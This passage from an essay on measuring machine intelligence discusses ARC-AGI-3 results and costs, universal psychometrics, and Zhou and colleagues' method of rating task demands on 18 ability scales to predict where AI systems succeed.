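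The recent results are still a great advance. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it can learn new games of this kind with less practice than people need. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game if the foundation's test set has 55 games, while human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Several models now score close to 100%, so the benchmark is of little use for comparing them.

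### Rating the task instead of the test-taker

Hernández-Orallo has long argued for measuring people, animals and machines with the same tools. Chollet criticises this programme, known as universal psychometrics, for seeking a single absolute scale. More recent work in the same tradition produces a profile of abilities instead of a single score. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, proceed in three steps:

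1. They rate how much each test question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A language model does the rating, following written descriptions of each level.
2. They give a system the questions and see how its success falls as the demand on each scale rises. The level at which it would succeed about half the time is its ability on that scale.
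3. They train a second program to predict, from the demands of a new question, whether the system will get it right.

Zhou and colleagues tried this with 15 language models and 63 tasks. Their predictions were better than those of programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially for kinds of task that were new to the predictor. *Scales++* (2025) later used such ratings to choose small sets of questions and so reduce the cost of testing a model.

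An overall score can't predict which tasks a system will do well. Suppose a benchmark has 50 questions that need a lot of knowledge but little reasoning, and 50 that need a lot of reasoning but little knowledge. One system gets 10 of the knowledge questions and all 50 of the reasoning questions right, and another gets all 50 of the knowledge questions and 10 of the reasoning questions right. Both score 60%, but a hospital that wants to look up drug interactions should choose the second system, and a firm that wants to fix conflicts in its delivery schedules should choose the first.

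The ratings also don't depend on who else takes the test. A question that requires level 4 reasoning still requires it after a better model comes out. By contrast, an IQ of 100 is the average for some population, and a score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves the human testers needed.

This method still depends on people, who wrote the descriptions of the levels and chose the 18 scales, which include social understanding and skill with words. They may also misjudge what is hard for a machine. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers, for example, is hard for a person but easy for a calculator. But the assumption that the scales suit machines is easier to test than most, because scales that don't suit them should lead to bad predictions about them. Comparing a machine's profile with a person's would still require measurement invariance, the condition that a level means the same for both.

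### Choosing a measure

A human-centred benchmark is a reasonable way to compare AI systems meant to do human work, provided that the systems use the same setup or each score comes with a description of the setup used. The benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. The universal intelligence measure has a much higher ceiling and could in principle rank a fly, a person and a computer program together, but there is no agreed way to calculate the ranking.

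The demand profile is the best of the three for predicting how well a system will do a particular job. An employer can rate the job's tasks on the same scales and see where they exceed the system's abilities. Neither an ARC-AGI-3 score nor a universal intelligence score would reveal that a system knows too little pharmacology. The profile can still miss demands that aren't on the list, so the employer should also try the system on a sample of the real work.

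Abilities that nobody has thought of are harder to find, and a human-centred test is the worst tool for finding them because it contains only tasks that people recognise. Legg and Hutter suggested that researchers could approximate their measure by generating programs at random and testing an agent in the environments those programs describe. Most of these environments would interest no one, and the total score would hide any unusual talent. But if a system did well in an environment where other capable systems failed, researchers would have reason to look more closely.

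A demand profile can help in a similar way when its predictions fail. If a system keeps correctly answering questions that should be far too hard for it, the scales may not cover one of its abilities. Researchers might have discovered Claude 3.5 Haiku's trick for dating journal volumes this way, if its profile had led them to expect wrong dates.
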